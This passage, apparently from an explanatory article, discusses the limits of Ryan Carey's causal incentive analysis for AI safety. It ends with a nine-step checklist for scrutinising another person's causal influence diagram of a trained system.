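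Carey gives reasons not to rely on the 2024 theorem in practice. Real systems can't respond well to every possible change, so they need not have a complete causal model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread over millions of numbers inside the network, where its designers can't easily read or change it. The theorem also guarantees only that a system knows about interventions, not about the counterfactuals used to define several incentives. Carey recommends testing whether advanced systems contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with programs that play chess and Othello.

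### Limits that the method's developers concede

Carey also acknowledges that the graphical tests can't measure how strong an incentive is. For that, researchers need data and further assumptions, or new definitions of incentives that are easier to test.

By 2024, only a few studies had used these incentive concepts in practical experiments. Carey attributes this partly to how much causal knowledge the concepts, like path-specific objectives, require. Most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. A redesigned system may also perform worse than the one it replaces, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

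He therefore suggests starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. If the problem is to get a system to explain its decisions, a response incentive could help identify which observations influenced a decision. But a designer would also need to know how much each observation mattered, and whether the system can explain itself at all.

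### A checklist for someone else's diagram

1. Ask which quantity the training code maximises, and compare it with the utility node.
2. Name a change to the environment after which the retrained system should behave differently. If possible, make that change in a small version and see whether it does.
3. Find out which later effects the training algorithm counts when it scores an action. Remove any arrow whose effect it ignores, and repeat the tests.
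4. Ask the drafter to justify each missing arrow on which a reassuring result depends.
5. For every component trained on data, ask where the data came from. Look for people whose reactions to the system affected it.
6. Check whether people or other programs could adapt to the system's policy after release, and when the next round of training will take place.
7. Split one important node in two, or merge two nodes, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, ask why the drafter chose that level of detail.
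8. If the graph only admits an incentive, ask for numbers before concluding that the system has it.
9. Look for tests of how fully this particular model, and not an older one, pursues goals in similar tasks.
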